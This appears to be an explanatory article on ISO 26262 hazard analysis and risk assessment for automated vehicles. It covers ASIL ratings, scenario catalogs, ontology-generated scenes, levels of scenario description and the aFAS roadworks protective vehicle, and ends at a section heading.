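# Hazard analysis and risk assessment under ISO 26262 for scenario catalogs of automated vehicles

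## What is a hazard analysis and risk assessment under ISO 26262?

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Functional safety means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of these systems, such as a brake controller that brakes for no reason or a steering motor that turns the wheels by itself. In the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), near the start of development, engineers list how malfunctions could harm people, rate each case, and set the top-level safety requirements that the rest of the project must meet.

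Engineers always rate a malfunction together with the circumstances in which the vehicle is driving, because sudden braking that harms nobody in an empty car park can kill on a busy motorway. For an ordinary car, a group of experts can list those circumstances from experience. Developers of automated vehicles increasingly take them from scenario catalogs, which are organized collections of the traffic scenes or scenarios that a vehicle may meet. Experts write some of these catalogs, and software generates others from rules or extracts them from driving data. The rating method is older than the catalogs and was made for short lists, but a catalog can hold far more entries than anyone could rate one by one.

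The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published ISO 26262 in 2011 as the automotive version of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. The second edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), added trucks, buses, trailers and motorcycles, and it remains current while ISO revises it. The HARA takes up one clause of Part 3, about seven pages, and is supported by an annex of examples. Most of the numbers engineers quote as the standard's thresholds come from this annex, which ISO marks "informative", meaning it gives guidance but is not binding.

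SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5. At Levels 1 and 2, the system helps a driver who keeps watching the road. At Level 3, it drives by itself under set conditions but may require a human to take over. At Level 4, it needs no human fallback inside its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it is designed for. At Level 5, it has no such limits.

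### From the item to the hazardous event

Companies rarely publish a HARA. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) provides a complete example and shows the order of the steps. It covers a vehicle that follows roadworks crews along the hard shoulder of German motorways and shields them from traffic.

The team begins with the item, which is the system or group of systems to which the team applies ISO 26262. The item definition describes what the item does, its boundaries and its operating conditions. It does not need to include a detailed design, which usually doesn't exist yet.

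The team extracts the item's functions from the definition and looks for malfunctioning behavior in each one, meaning a failure or any behavior that the designers did not intend. Brainstorming and checklists are common ways to do this. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is more systematic. The team combines each function with guide words such as "no" or "too large", so "steer" yields "no steering", "too much steering" and so on.

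Engineers next identify the hazards, which are potential sources of harm caused by malfunctioning behavior. Harm means physical injury or damage to people's health, so damage to the car alone does not count. Engineers describe hazards at the level of the whole vehicle, such as the car leaving its lane, rather than listing the many things that might cause them, such as a drop in a sensor's voltage.

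The definition excludes a large class of dangers that matter for automated driving. In *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles*, Ploeg, de Gelder and colleagues (2021) distinguish functional safety, which concerns malfunctioning components, from the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns the limits of sensors, perception and decision-making. If low sun blinds a camera, the camera has not malfunctioned, so any resulting crash falls under SOTIF, which has its own standard, ISO 21448.

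A hazardous event is a hazard combined with a scenario in which it can hurt someone. The team rates the hazardous event and derives a safety goal from the rating.

Stolte and colleagues went through the nominally sequential steps several times. They first planned for their vehicle to use the motorway's right lane as well as the hard shoulder, so that it could drive around obstacles on the shoulder. This was beyond the project's resources, so the team limited the item to the hard shoulder and the acceleration and deceleration lanes, at 10 km/h with a tolerance of 2 km/h. Every such change to the item requires revisiting the list of hazardous events.

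### Scene, situation and scenario

ISO 26262 calls the circumstances in which a hazard occurs an "operational situation", defined as a "scenario that can occur during a vehicle's life". Its examples, which *A Scenario-Based Approach to Assess Exposure for ASIL Determination* (2014) repeats, are driving, parking and maintenance. This definition was precise enough for brakes and steering, but it defines a situation as a scenario, and in automated driving those are technical terms with different meanings.

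The usual reference for these meanings is *Defining and Substantiating the Terms Scene, Situation, and Scenario for Automated Driving* (Ulbrich, Menzel and colleagues, 2015), which defines a scene as a snapshot of the surroundings. A scene contains the scenery (lanes, curbs, signs and everything else that stays in place, along with weather and light), the dynamic elements (those that move or could move), the states and abilities of the road users, and the relations among all of these. Ulbrich and colleagues rejected some earlier definitions that let a scene last as long as a maneuver, because it is hard to determine when one maneuver ends and the next scene should begin. They add that only a simulation can offer a complete scene, since every observer on a real road has a partial and uncertain view.

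A situation, in their usage, is one road user's interpretation of the scene when deciding how to act. Suppose an automated vehicle approaches a junction while a cyclist rides in the same direction on a physically separate lane. The scene is the same whether the vehicle is going straight on or turning right. If it is going straight on, the cyclist may be irrelevant and is then not part of the situation, but if it has to turn right across the cycle lane, the cyclist matters a great deal.

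A scenario is a sequence of scenes over time, and it may specify actions, events and goals. For example, overtaking a truck is a scenario that lasts several seconds, and each instant of it is a scene.

"Operational situation" could therefore mean any of the three. Stolte and colleagues argue that a HARA needs an objective outside view, which rules out one road user's situation, so they write "operational scenario" instead. Yet the same four researchers, writing about the same vehicle in *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues, 2018), took the standard's "situation" to mean a scene and built their analysis from snapshots. "Event" is also ambiguous because it can mean an instant or a stretch of time, so Stolte and colleagues prefer "hazardous scenario" to "hazardous event".

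The exposure rating measures how much a vehicle is in an operational situation, so its value depends on what the analyst counts as an operational situation. ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, has the same problem. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that the standard keeps ISO 26262's definition of exposure, but its diagrams link exposure to a "scenario" and omit the operational situation.

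### Severity, exposure and controllability

The team gives each hazardous event three ratings. Severity (S) is how badly people could be hurt. Exposure (E) is how often the vehicle is in the scenario, or for how much of its operating time. Controllability (C) is how likely the people involved are to avoid the harm by reacting in time.

| Class | Severity | Exposure, by share of operating time | Exposure, by frequency | Controllability |
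|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | S0: no injuries; at most a 10% chance of any injury | E0: incredible | E0: incredible | C0: controllable in general |
| 1 | S1: light and moderate injuries; more than a 10% chance of AIS 1–6 | E1: very low; no figure given | E1: less than once a year for the great majority of drivers | C1: simply controllable; 99% or more of people avoid the harm |
| 2 | S2: severe injuries, survival probable; more than a 10% chance of AIS 3–6 | E2: low; under 1% | E2: a few times a year for the great majority of drivers | C2: normally controllable; 90% to 99% avoid it |
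| 3 | S3: survival uncertain, or fatal injuries; more than a 10% chance of AIS 5–6 | E3: medium; 1% to 10% | E3: once a month or more for an average driver | C3: difficult to control or uncontrollable; under 90% avoid it |
| 4 | – | E4: high; over 10% | E4: on almost every drive | – |

AIS is the Abbreviated Injury Scale, a medical scale from 0 (no injury) to 6 (the most extreme injuries, including fatal ones). An event belongs in the highest severity class whose condition it meets.

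Exposure has two scales because some faults have an immediate effect, while others have none until a later event. Kugler Maag, a consultancy, gives headlights that go out during a night drive as an example of a fault with an immediate effect. Such a fault is dangerous only if it occurs while the car is in the dark. The chance of that grows with the share of operating time the car spends in the dark, so analysts use the time scale. A failed airbag, however, can go unnoticed for months until there is a collision. The relevant exposure is then how often collisions happen, not how long they last, so analysts count occurrences.

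Choosing between the time scale and the frequency scale can change a rating considerably. Kugler Maag gives 400 operating hours a year as the usual assumption for a passenger car, so 1% is four hours and 10% is forty. A hypothetical driver who backs out of a parking space 600 times a year, for 15 seconds each time, spends two and a half hours a year doing so. That is under 1% of operating time, so the situation rates E2 on the time scale, but it rates E4 on the frequency scale because it happens on almost every drive. An analyst would use the time scale for a brake that locks up while the car is reversing, and the frequency scale for a rear sensor that failed unnoticed a week earlier.

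Schranner, Abassi Misheni and Warnecke (2020), in *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development*, note that controllability depends on whether the driver or other road users nearby can avert the accident. The other road users' ability to do so becomes important once nobody is driving. Analysts must also allow for foreseeable misuse, and the standard's example is drivers who follow the car in front too closely. Schranner and colleagues also distinguish exposure from severity and controllability, which helps with large catalogs. Exposure is the same for every technical variant of an item because all variants meet the same traffic, while severity and controllability change with the vehicle's weight, power and design.

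Where there is reasonable doubt between two classes, the team must choose the higher one.

### The ASIL table

The three classes together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest). An event rated QM (quality management) needs only ordinary quality processes and no special safety requirement.

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
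| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

The ASIL can be found by adding the class numbers for severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C). A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything less gives QM. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) uses this sum to explain why E4, S3 and C3 lead to ASIL D. The sum doesn't apply if any class is zero, because such an event needs no ASIL. For example, Stolte and colleagues rate unwanted acceleration under a human driver as S3, E4 and C0. The sum of 7 would suggest ASIL A, but the correct result is QM because the driver can brake.

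Adding the class numbers is roughly like adding logarithms, which amounts to multiplying the quantities behind them. This is because the exposure thresholds on the time scale rise in steps of ten, and so do the controllability thresholds when expressed as the share of people who fail to avoid the harm (up to 1% in C1, up to 10% in C2 and more than 10% in C3). Severity fits this pattern less well. Nobody has measured whether an S3 injury is ten times as bad as an S2 injury, but in the table a change of one severity class counts as much as a tenfold change in exposure.

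None of the three ratings concerns how likely the malfunction itself is. One can write the risk as

R = F(f, C, S), with f = E × λ,

where f is how often the hazardous event occurs and λ is the rate at which the item fails. The HARA settles E, C and S and leaves λ open. The ASIL then determines which of the standard's requirements apply to the development, and those requirements are there to keep failures and design errors rare enough. *Risk Management Core* (2023) criticizes this construction for leaving the risk implicit, and the table bears the criticism out. Six different combinations lead to ASIL B, among them a frequent event with light injuries (S1, E4, C3) and a rare one that may kill (S3, E2, C3), and nobody can tell from the letter which of them it was.

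Here is one row worked through for an ordinary car. The car, the figures and the ratings are invented.

The item is an automatic emergency brake. Its malfunctioning behavior is a command for full braking with nothing ahead, and the hazard is unintended full deceleration of the vehicle. In the scenario, the car travels at 130 km/h on a dry motorway with another car 20 meters behind. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and both cars brake at 9 m/s², the cars collide with a speed difference of about 49 km/h. The team is unsure whether the severity is S2 or S3 and chooses S3 because the crash could set off others. It estimates that cars spend about 5% of their operating time on a motorway with someone this close behind, so exposure is E3. Far fewer than 90% of following drivers would avoid the collision, so controllability is C3. The three class numbers add up to 9, which corresponds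 to ASIL C.

Two rows in Stolte and colleagues' hazard analysis show how much the malfunction matters when the scenario stays the same. In both, their protective vehicle, driven by a human, travels in a convoy at up to 90 km/h and brakes unexpectedly. They assume that the vehicle behind follows at a distance of 35 meters, reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². They rate unexpected braking at 4 m/s² as C2 and maximum braking as C3, which raises the ASIL from B to C. The stopping distances support these ratings. At 90 km/h, the vehicle behind needs about 90 meters to stop. It has about 113 meters if the vehicle in front brakes at 4 m/s², but only about 87 meters if that vehicle brakes at 6 m/s².

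Every hazardous event with an ASIL needs a safety goal. For the invented emergency brake, the goal might be "prevent full braking without an obstacle". According to Schranner and colleagues' account of the standard, the team may merge similar goals, and the merged goal takes the highest ASIL among its events. Suppose the same false braking at 30 km/h in town is rated S1, E4 and C2, which gives ASIL A. One goal can cover both this event and the earlier one, at ASIL C. Stolte and colleagues reduced their whole table to 17 goals in this way. In the invented example, adding more events at ASIL A would not change the goal's rating, but overlooking one event at ASIL D would leave it too low.

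### Why planned safety mechanisms do not count

In the first rating, engineers must ignore any safety mechanisms that they plan for the item or that an earlier version of it already had, even though they often know from the start how they intend to catch a malfunction. Such mechanisms "shall not be considered", according to the standard as quoted by Bagschik and colleagues.

Crediting a planned safety mechanism in the rating would make the reasoning circular. Suppose the designers of the hypothetical emergency brake plan a second sensor that must confirm an obstacle and cuts off false braking within a fraction of a second. If the team credited this sensor, it would assume that almost every following driver could cope, so controllability would drop from C3 to C1 and the sum would be 7, or ASIL A. The developers would then build the sensor and its software to ASIL A, but the rating is only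 that low because the sensor works. Without it the event is rated ASIL C, so whatever prevents the event has to meet the requirements of ASIL C.

The ban covers mechanisms inside the item. A measure outside the item can count if it is available and sufficiently independent. For example, electronic stability control may make a fault in a separate chassis system easier to control.

A team can still lower a rating by splitting a hazardous event, provided that the part it splits off gets its own rating. Stolte and colleagues did this for a protective vehicle, whose initial safety goals included not crossing the markings of the hard shoulder. That goal led to high ratings for the environment sensors, control logic and actuators. They then separated steering beyond a specified maximum angle from steering within it. Within the limit, the vehicle drifts into the motorway lane more slowly and other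 drivers have a better chance to react, so the goal about the markings fell from ASIL D to ASIL B. This comes close to crediting a safety mechanism, but it arguably stays within the rule against doing so because the team wrote a separate safety goal for the steering limit and rated it ASIL D.

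## What does a scenario catalog contain, and in how much detail?

A HARA can rate only the scenarios in its catalog. If the catalog has no level crossings, nobody assesses the effects of a braking failure at one. The scenarios a catalog is likely to miss depend on whether it comes from experts, rules or recordings.

### Experts, rules and recordings

Expert lists are usually short. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, worked with about 50 scenarios derived from the situations that typically precede American crashes, according to *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2024), a review by DGITM, the French government's transport directorate. The review also describes how experts wrote a new list at a seminar in September 2024, where DGITM asked ministry officials and engineers for scenarios under seven headings, including driving-test maneuvers, typical accidents, conflicts at junctions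 and situations that call for courtesy. The participants proposed a cyclist who leaves the cycle lane to overtake another cyclist, a truck stuck in a junction, and a driver at a roundabout who makes a U-turn without going around it.

The seminar was useful because its lists went beyond existing ones, but this also means that earlier experts had missed things, and another seminar would probably find more. In *Ontology based Scene Creation for the Development of Automated Vehicles*, Bagschik, Menzel and Maurer (2017) call experts' scenario writing "more creative than systematic". They think experts are good at finding difficult or unlikely scenarios, but not at finding every combination.

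Engineers define the elements of traffic and the rules for combining them, and software generates every combination those rules allow, including routine ones that experts would not bother to list. The software cannot generate scenarios that depend on elements nobody entered. DGITM has promoted this approach since 2022 but acknowledges that generation alone cannot show whether someone has left out a reasonably foreseeable scenario.

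Recorded drives contain situations that nobody thought of. Ploeg and colleagues, whose method is meant for road approval in Singapore, split these recordings at "events", moments when something changes, such as when a driver presses the brake pedal. They describe each piece with parameters, estimate how the values are distributed, and draw new values to create variations, sampling more often from the extremes, where the dangerous cases are. Each scenario gets tags for weather, road type and the other vehicle's maneuver. They prefer tags to fixed categories because the same scenario can occur on a highway and in a city, and fixed categories would require two entries for it.

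Only recordings of everyday traffic show how often a scenario happens. In *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) explain that a continuous flow of data from vehicles on the road can provide exposure values. They add that organizations usually collect data in one region or country, and that covering the improbable scenarios takes more data than one organization can gather. Ploeg and colleagues note that people may drive differently around automated vehicles, so recordings of today's traffic may not match the traffic in which those vehicles will operate.

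The sources fill some of each other's gaps. *Defining operating scenarios*, a guide by Hawkins from an assurance program at the University of York, recommends defining the scenarios with a systematic method, having people with different experience review them, and then checking them against data from vehicles in operation.

### Generating scenes from an ontology

Bagschik, Menzel and Maurer looked for a better generator because an earlier database for the roadworks vehicle had produced many scenes that were physically impossible or made no sense. A database can store the words "truck" and "hard shoulder" without recording what they mean, so the developers had to handle bad combinations as exceptions. Anyone checking the developers' assumptions had to find them in the processing steps.

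Bagschik and colleagues replaced the database with an ontology, a machine-readable model of the concepts in a field and the rules that connect them. An ontology holds general knowledge, for example that a motorway has lanes and may have a crash barrier, and individual cases, such as one stretch of road with two cars on it. Other researchers had used ontologies to interpret sensor data, applying the general knowledge to draw conclusions about an observed case. Bagschik and colleagues instead derived every case that the general knowledge allows.

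Much of that knowledge came from German guidelines for building and marking roads. Experts supplied what the guidelines leave out, such as how the elements depend on one another. For example, separate speed limits for each lane require at least three lanes in one direction. The vehicle's intended functions then narrow the selection of scenes, since a vehicle that only drives on the hard shoulder needs only scenes that have one. The paper recommends that developers record such exclusions explicitly so that others can trace them.

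The ontology has five layers and adapts an earlier model with four. The right-hand column gives each layer's description of one simple scene.

| Layer | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road | Layout, geometry and connections of the lanes | Two lanes and a hard shoulder |
| 2. Traffic infrastructure | Signs, markings and barriers, and the traffic rules they express | Solid lines at the edges, a dashed line between the lanes, crash barriers |
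| 3. Temporary changes | Roadworks and other changes that last up to a day | None |
| 4. Objects | Road users and their maneuvers | A blue car behind a yellow car starts to change to the left lane |
| 5. Environment | Weather and its effects | Normal weather and temperature |

The software generates the road first, building every combination of mandatory and optional parts that the rules permit for each layout. It then works out the relative positions of neighboring parts. For example, if the hard shoulder is to the right of a lane, that lane is to the left of the hard shoulder.

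Each lane has a set number of positions, one behind the other. The software then distributes a set number of vehicles over these positions in every possible way. The positions show only whether one car is in front of, behind or beside another, not the distance between them in meters.

Many of the resulting scenes are duplicates. A blue car behind a yellow car counts as the same scene as a yellow car behind a blue car, so the software keeps only one. A car behind a truck and a truck behind a car count as different scenes.

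From this arrangement, the software then derives whether each vehicle could follow, approach, fall back, change lanes or start from a standstill. A rule sets the conditions for each maneuver. For example, a car can change to the left if there is a lane on its left and no car occupies the positions beside and in front of it in that lane. Finally, the software deletes invalid or forbidden combinations, such as a truck overtaking where trucks may not overtake, and combines the remaining scenes with a few weather settings.

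That deletion step needs care in a HARA. Bagschik and colleagues note that a scene with two cars changing lanes toward the same spot is invalid in a catalog of normal driving but useful to analysts looking for critical scenes. The same is true of the overtaking truck. Drivers break such rules, and under ISO 26262 analysts should allow for foreseeable misuse, so a catalog without forbidden maneuvers could lack some of the scenes in which a malfunction does the most harm.

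Sources also differ on the order of the steps. Bagschik and colleagues build each scene starting with the road and work upward. When the danger is a collision between two road users, DGITM advises starting with their maneuvers and adding the surroundings afterward. It recommends starting with the surroundings only where they are the reason for caution, such as at a bus stop or beside a row of parked cars, where the vehicle should slow down almost regardless of what anyone else is doing.

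### How large the generated catalog becomes

The method was tested on German motorways. Its ontology has 284 classes (concepts such as "lane" or "truck"), 762 logical axioms (statements about how the classes relate) and 75 rules. For three vehicles on one three-lane motorway setup in good weather, the software generated 1,016 scenes. If each lane has three positions and all the vehicles are cars, there are 84 ways to place them, so each placement allows about twelve combinations of maneuvers on average. With duplicates included, the catalog would have been more than three times as large.

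In a separate run, the software generated 652 road setups without vehicles, with two, three or four lanes and different traffic rules. The paper does not combine the two results. If every setup allowed 1,016 scenes, as the three-lane motorway did, the catalog would contain about 660,000 scenes (1,016 × 652). This is a rough illustration, because a two-lane road has fewer positions for vehicles and a four-lane road has more.

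One expert who spent five minutes on each scene would need about 55,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work, to assess a single malfunction in good weather. A HARA normally takes a group of experts. The catalog also lacked roadworks, because its third layer had not yet been implemented.

Bagschik and colleagues respond that nobody has to read the catalog, because reviewers can check the much smaller ontology instead. If its elements and rules are correct, the software will combine them correctly. Checking the ontology is a good way to find a missing type of road or vehicle, but it doesn't produce severity or controllability ratings. Those depend on the whole scene, so no one can rate a lane or a truck by itself. Bagschik and colleagues acknowledge that experts would need suitable abstractions before they could run a HARA on such a catalog, but do not specify which ones.

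Even the complete set lacks some scenes. The positions ignore vehicle size, so the software never places two motorcycles beside one long truck. It also leaves out roads that deviate from the guidelines. Only data from real traffic can reveal such roads, so the paper recommends using its method alongside recordings.

### The sixth layer

Researchers in the German PEGASUS project, which covered motorways, later added a sixth layer for digital information. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) then revised the whole model for cities. Earlier papers had renamed the layers and moved objects between them, and cities have far more objects beside the road than motorways do.

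In the revised model, Layer 1 includes signs and markings as well as the road. Layer 2 now holds roadside structures such as buildings, trees and guardrails. Layers 3 to 5 still cover temporary changes, dynamic objects and the environment, and Layer 6 covers messages between vehicles and the current state of traffic lights.

An object can change layers. A tree beside the road belongs to Layer 2, but while it is falling it has a trajectory and belongs to Layer 4. If it lies on the road for the whole scenario, it is a temporary change and belongs to Layer 3. Scholtes and colleagues also question the one-day limit for temporary changes and suggest deciding case by case, because German rules for roadworks, markings and temporary buildings set limits ranging from a day to several months.

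Layer 6 matters most for vehicles that act on messages. Suppose two vehicles approach a junction where neither can see the other, and one announces by radio that it will turn left. A catalog needs both the actual turn, which belongs to Layer 4, and the message, which belongs to Layer 6, because the message may be wrong.

The model leaves out anything that depends on one road user's point of view, including goals and expectations. Whether a parked van hides a pedestrian depends on where the observer is, so an analyst has to derive it from the positions of the van, the pedestrian and the observer. The omission fits the objective outside view that Stolte and colleagues asked for in a HARA, but it means the catalog doesn't list some dangerous conditions directly.

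Ontologies can help find such conditions in recordings. In *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving*, Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022) built an ontology of urban traffic on the six layers and applied it to drone-filmed scenarios to detect factors that tend to go with higher risk. One of their examples is a kindergarten at pick-up time, when children are likely to be near the road and may move unpredictably. An analyst can recognize this factor before any car has to brake hard.

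### One scenario at three levels of detail

In the generated motorway scenes, a car may follow a truck, but the speed and distance are not specified. Whether this is enough detail depends on who is using the catalog. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) collects what each phase of ISO 26262 requires of a scenario.

In the concept phase, which includes the HARA, experts must be able to write and discuss scenarios in natural language, with an organized vocabulary so that they all use terms the same way. During system development, engineers need ranges of physical values in a formal notation, because they can verify a requirement such as "keep a safe distance" only once it is expressed in meters. Testers need an exact value for every parameter so that they can repeat a test, and a format that a machine can read efficiently.

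No single description can do all of this. People cannot read compact data files, machines have trouble processing ordinary language, and a range does not specify the exact values a test needs. Menzel and colleagues therefore proposed three levels of description, with a conversion from each level to the next.

A functional scenario describes the road users and their relations in words. A logical scenario describes them with parameters, each with a range of values, and sometimes includes probability distributions or conditions that link several parameters. A concrete scenario has one value for every parameter.

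Menzel and colleagues give the example of a car following a truck through a curve in the right lane of a two-lane motorway. They describe it using only lane width, curve radius and the positions of the vehicles. The table adds speeds, and all its numbers are invented.

| Element | Functional | Logical | Concrete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanes | Two-lane motorway | Lane width 3.50 to 3.75 m | 3.75 m |
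| Course of the road | Curve | Radius 400 to 2,000 m | 400 m |
| Car | In the right lane | Speed 60 to 90 km/h | 80 km/h |
| Truck | In the right lane | Speed 60 to 90 km/h | 80 km/h |
| Relation | The car follows the truck | Gap 10 to 80 m, with the truck farther along the lane than the car | 15 m |

Engineers convert a functional scenario to a logical one by assigning parameters to each word. "Curve" becomes a radius, and "follows" becomes the condition that the truck is farther along the lane. They can also create a new functional scenario by replacing a word with another from the vocabulary, such as "curve" with "straight".

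A continuous range contains infinitely many values, so the number of possible concrete scenarios has no natural limit. Combining only ten values from each of the five ranges in the table produces 100,000 concrete scenarios from one short sentence about a car and a truck.

### Why the HARA starts with words

Menzel and colleagues assign the functional level to the HARA because the experts who carry out the analysis have to understand the scenarios, discuss them and add new ones. Describing each scenario in a few words also keeps the list short.

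The words omit much of what determines the ratings, however. Suppose the car and the truck are both driving at 80 km/h when a malfunction makes the car accelerate at 2 m/s². If the truck keeps its speed and nobody intervenes, the car hits the truck with a speed difference of

Δv = √(2 × a × d),

where a is the acceleration and d is the gap. With a gap of 15 meters, the car hits the truck after about four seconds with a speed difference of 28 km/h. With a gap of 60 meters, it takes almost eight seconds and the difference is 56 km/h. The longer gap leads to a harder impact, which may raise the severity class, but it also gives people twice as long to react, which may lower the controllability class. "Follows" covers both cases.

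The word "curve" is just as imprecise. If the steering fails and the car continues straight, it drifts sideways relative to the lane by about s² / (2R), where s is the distance traveled and R is the radius of the curve. A car 1.75 meters wide in the middle of a 3.75-meter lane has one meter of space on each side. At 80 km/h, it reaches the lane marking after 1.3 seconds if the radius is 400 meters, and after 2.8 seconds if it is 2,000 meters.

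Hawkins advises keeping scenarios as simple as possible, so that they can cover the vehicle's surroundings, without omitting characteristics that could affect the hazard analysis. Analysts can add a few numbers where they matter, as Stolte and colleagues did by assuming a following distance of 35 meters. Each added number makes the scenario rarer, which affects its exposure rating.

To address this problem, DGITM suggests that the authorities publish broad families of scenarios and that each manufacturer identify and justify the most extreme concrete scenarios in each family. A vehicle that responds safely to those should also cope with the milder ones. This works if everyone agrees on what "extreme" means, but in the acceleration example no single gap is the worst, because the longest gives the hardest impact and the shortest leaves the least time.

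Converting a scenario from words to numbers also narrows it. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, notes that a logical scenario contains more information than its functional version but covers fewer possibilities, because engineers may not have identified every factor that matters. "A car follows a truck in a curve" includes an icy road and a truck with badly secured cargo, but the logical scenario in the invented table does not, because it has no parameter for the road surface or the truck's load. A team that discarded the functional description after converting it would lose those cases without noticing.

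Menzel and colleagues reserved concrete scenarios for testing, but researchers now propose them for hazard analysis as well. *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (Putze, de Graaff and colleagues, 2026) lists the HARA among the uses of concrete scenarios that software generates from broader classes. Scenarios used for this purpose have to be diverse, because an analyst would learn very little from a thousand near-copies of one overtaking maneuver. Putze and colleagues measure how much road users' trajectories differ between scenarios and combine these differences into a score for the whole collection.

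### Abstract scenarios

The "abstract scenario" is now a level between the functional and the logical scenario. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025), in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*, trace its first definition to 2021. It is a formal list of conditions that must hold, without instructions for bringing them about. For the car and the truck, the conditions might be that both stay in the right lane, that the car stays behind the truck, and that the gap shrinks for ten seconds. Any course of events that meets these conditions belongs to the scenario, whatever the speeds are.

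*Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) describes abstract scenarios as a machine-readable version of functional ones. Abstract scenarios ease one of the conflicts Menzel and colleagues found, because a computer can process a relation such as "behind" before anyone chooses a range of distances. Logical scenarios could in principle contain such relations too, since Menzel and colleagues allowed for conditions that link parameters, such as one vehicle being faster than another. But according to Neurohr and colleagues, this option went unnoticed in practice and never became part of the standard file format.

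Examples are harder to generate from an abstract scenario than from a logical scenario whose parameters are independent. For the logical scenario, software can pick a value from each range, but for the abstract one it must solve a system of constraints to find even one course of events that fits.

Neurohr and colleagues also distinguished two meanings of the term "concrete scenario". It can mean a complete record of how everyone moved, or only the starting conditions from which the movements follow. Testers need the second kind because the vehicle under test has to choose its own path. A HARA needs it too, because a malfunction cannot change the car's path if the scenario already fixes its every movement.

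### Safety Pool and other current databases

The University of Warwick manages Safety Pool, a British database. In July 2026, the university's *Projects and initiatives* page gave Safety Pool's size as more than 250,000 scenarios. The university's *Test Scenario* page describes it as the world's largest public scenario database for automated driving tests.

Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade publication, reports that the scenarios come in two file formats from the standards organization ASAM. OpenDRIVE 1.6 describes the roads, and OpenSCENARIO 1.1 describes what happens on them. According to Safety Pool's documentation (2021), its description language has two levels of detail, and the database stores scenarios at the more detailed one, which simulators can run and people can still read. Each scenario also has tags for its content, such as junctions, and for other information, such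 as its hazard level. The tags follow an ASAM standard that includes a British classification of operational design domains.

This catalog is mainly for testers. An analyst can use its tags to find every scenario at a junction, but would still have to condense the results into functional scenarios before a group could rate them. At five minutes per entry, rating all of them individually for a single malfunction would take more than 20,000 hours.

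Safety Pool has about 250 times as many entries as the 1,016 motorway scenes of Bagschik and colleagues, but these counts can't be used to compare how much traffic each covers. The motorway scenes differ in arrangement or maneuver, while entries in a simulation database may differ only in a speed or a distance, so a single functional scenario can fill a database by itself, as in the example of the car and the truck.

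Other databases include StreetWise, ADScene and scenario.center. Op den Camp and de Gelder report that such databases differ in structure and format, and that many serve a single application. The European research project SUNRISE developed a shared layer for searching several of them at once. Its successor, SYNERGIES, has a budget of about €18.6 million and draws on Safety Pool, ADScene and StreetWise, among others, according to the EU's research portal CORDIS. One of the project's tasks is to develop measures of how well a selection of scenarios represents and covers an operational design domain.

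## What happens when every scene is combined with every malfunction?

Engineers turn a scenario catalog into a hazard analysis by pairing its scenes with the malfunctions of a particular vehicle, so the number of pairs grows with both lists. Researchers in the German project aFAS did this for a driverless vehicle that shields roadworks on the hard shoulder. They did the analysis twice, once by storing every combination in a database and once by working through the hazards in a group of experts. They published the counts from the database and the experts' full table, so outsiders can compare the two analyses.

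### The aFAS project

Eight partners started aFAS in August 2014 with federal funding. The truck maker MAN led the group, which included three suppliers of brakes, steering and electronics, two universities and two road authorities. According to *follow me autonomously*, an article by MAN's parent company Traton, a vehicle hits mobile roadworks once a day on average in Bavaria alone. Severe or fatal injuries most often affect the drivers of the protective vehicles.

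In 2015, *Towards Automated Driving*, by Stolte, Reschka and colleagues, described how a typical job would run. A worker drives the protective vehicle from the depot to the site, stops on the hard shoulder and climbs into the maintenance vehicle in front, which does the work, such as mowing the roadside. From there the worker switches on the automation, and the empty protective vehicle follows at about 10 km/h with its warning board facing the traffic. Nobody supervises it, because the team wanted people out of the vehicle and assumed that a worker in front could not keep watching it all day.

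The vehicle has four operating modes. In Manual Mode, a person drives it like any other truck. Safe Halt stops it and keeps it stationary. In Follow Mode, it stays 80 to 100 meters behind the maintenance vehicle and uses a camera and radar to keep to the hard shoulder. Where an acceleration or deceleration lane replaces the shoulder, the worker selects Coupled Mode. The vehicle then closes the gap to about 10 meters, ignores the lane markings, and copies the maintenance vehicle's motion using data it receives by radio.

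The vehicle also enters Safe Halt when it detects a fault or leaves the conditions it can handle. Nolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017), in *Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles*, call this safe state an "enabling factor" of the project. At 10 km/h on a hard shoulder, stopping is an acceptable response in any scenario, whereas a car in the middle lane of a motorway cannot simply stop.

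The edition of ISO 26262 then in force covered only vehicles up to 3.5 tonnes, and the protective vehicle was heavier. The team applied the standard anyway, to prepare for a later production model and to find out whether the standard works for a vehicle without a driver.

### From skills to malfunctions

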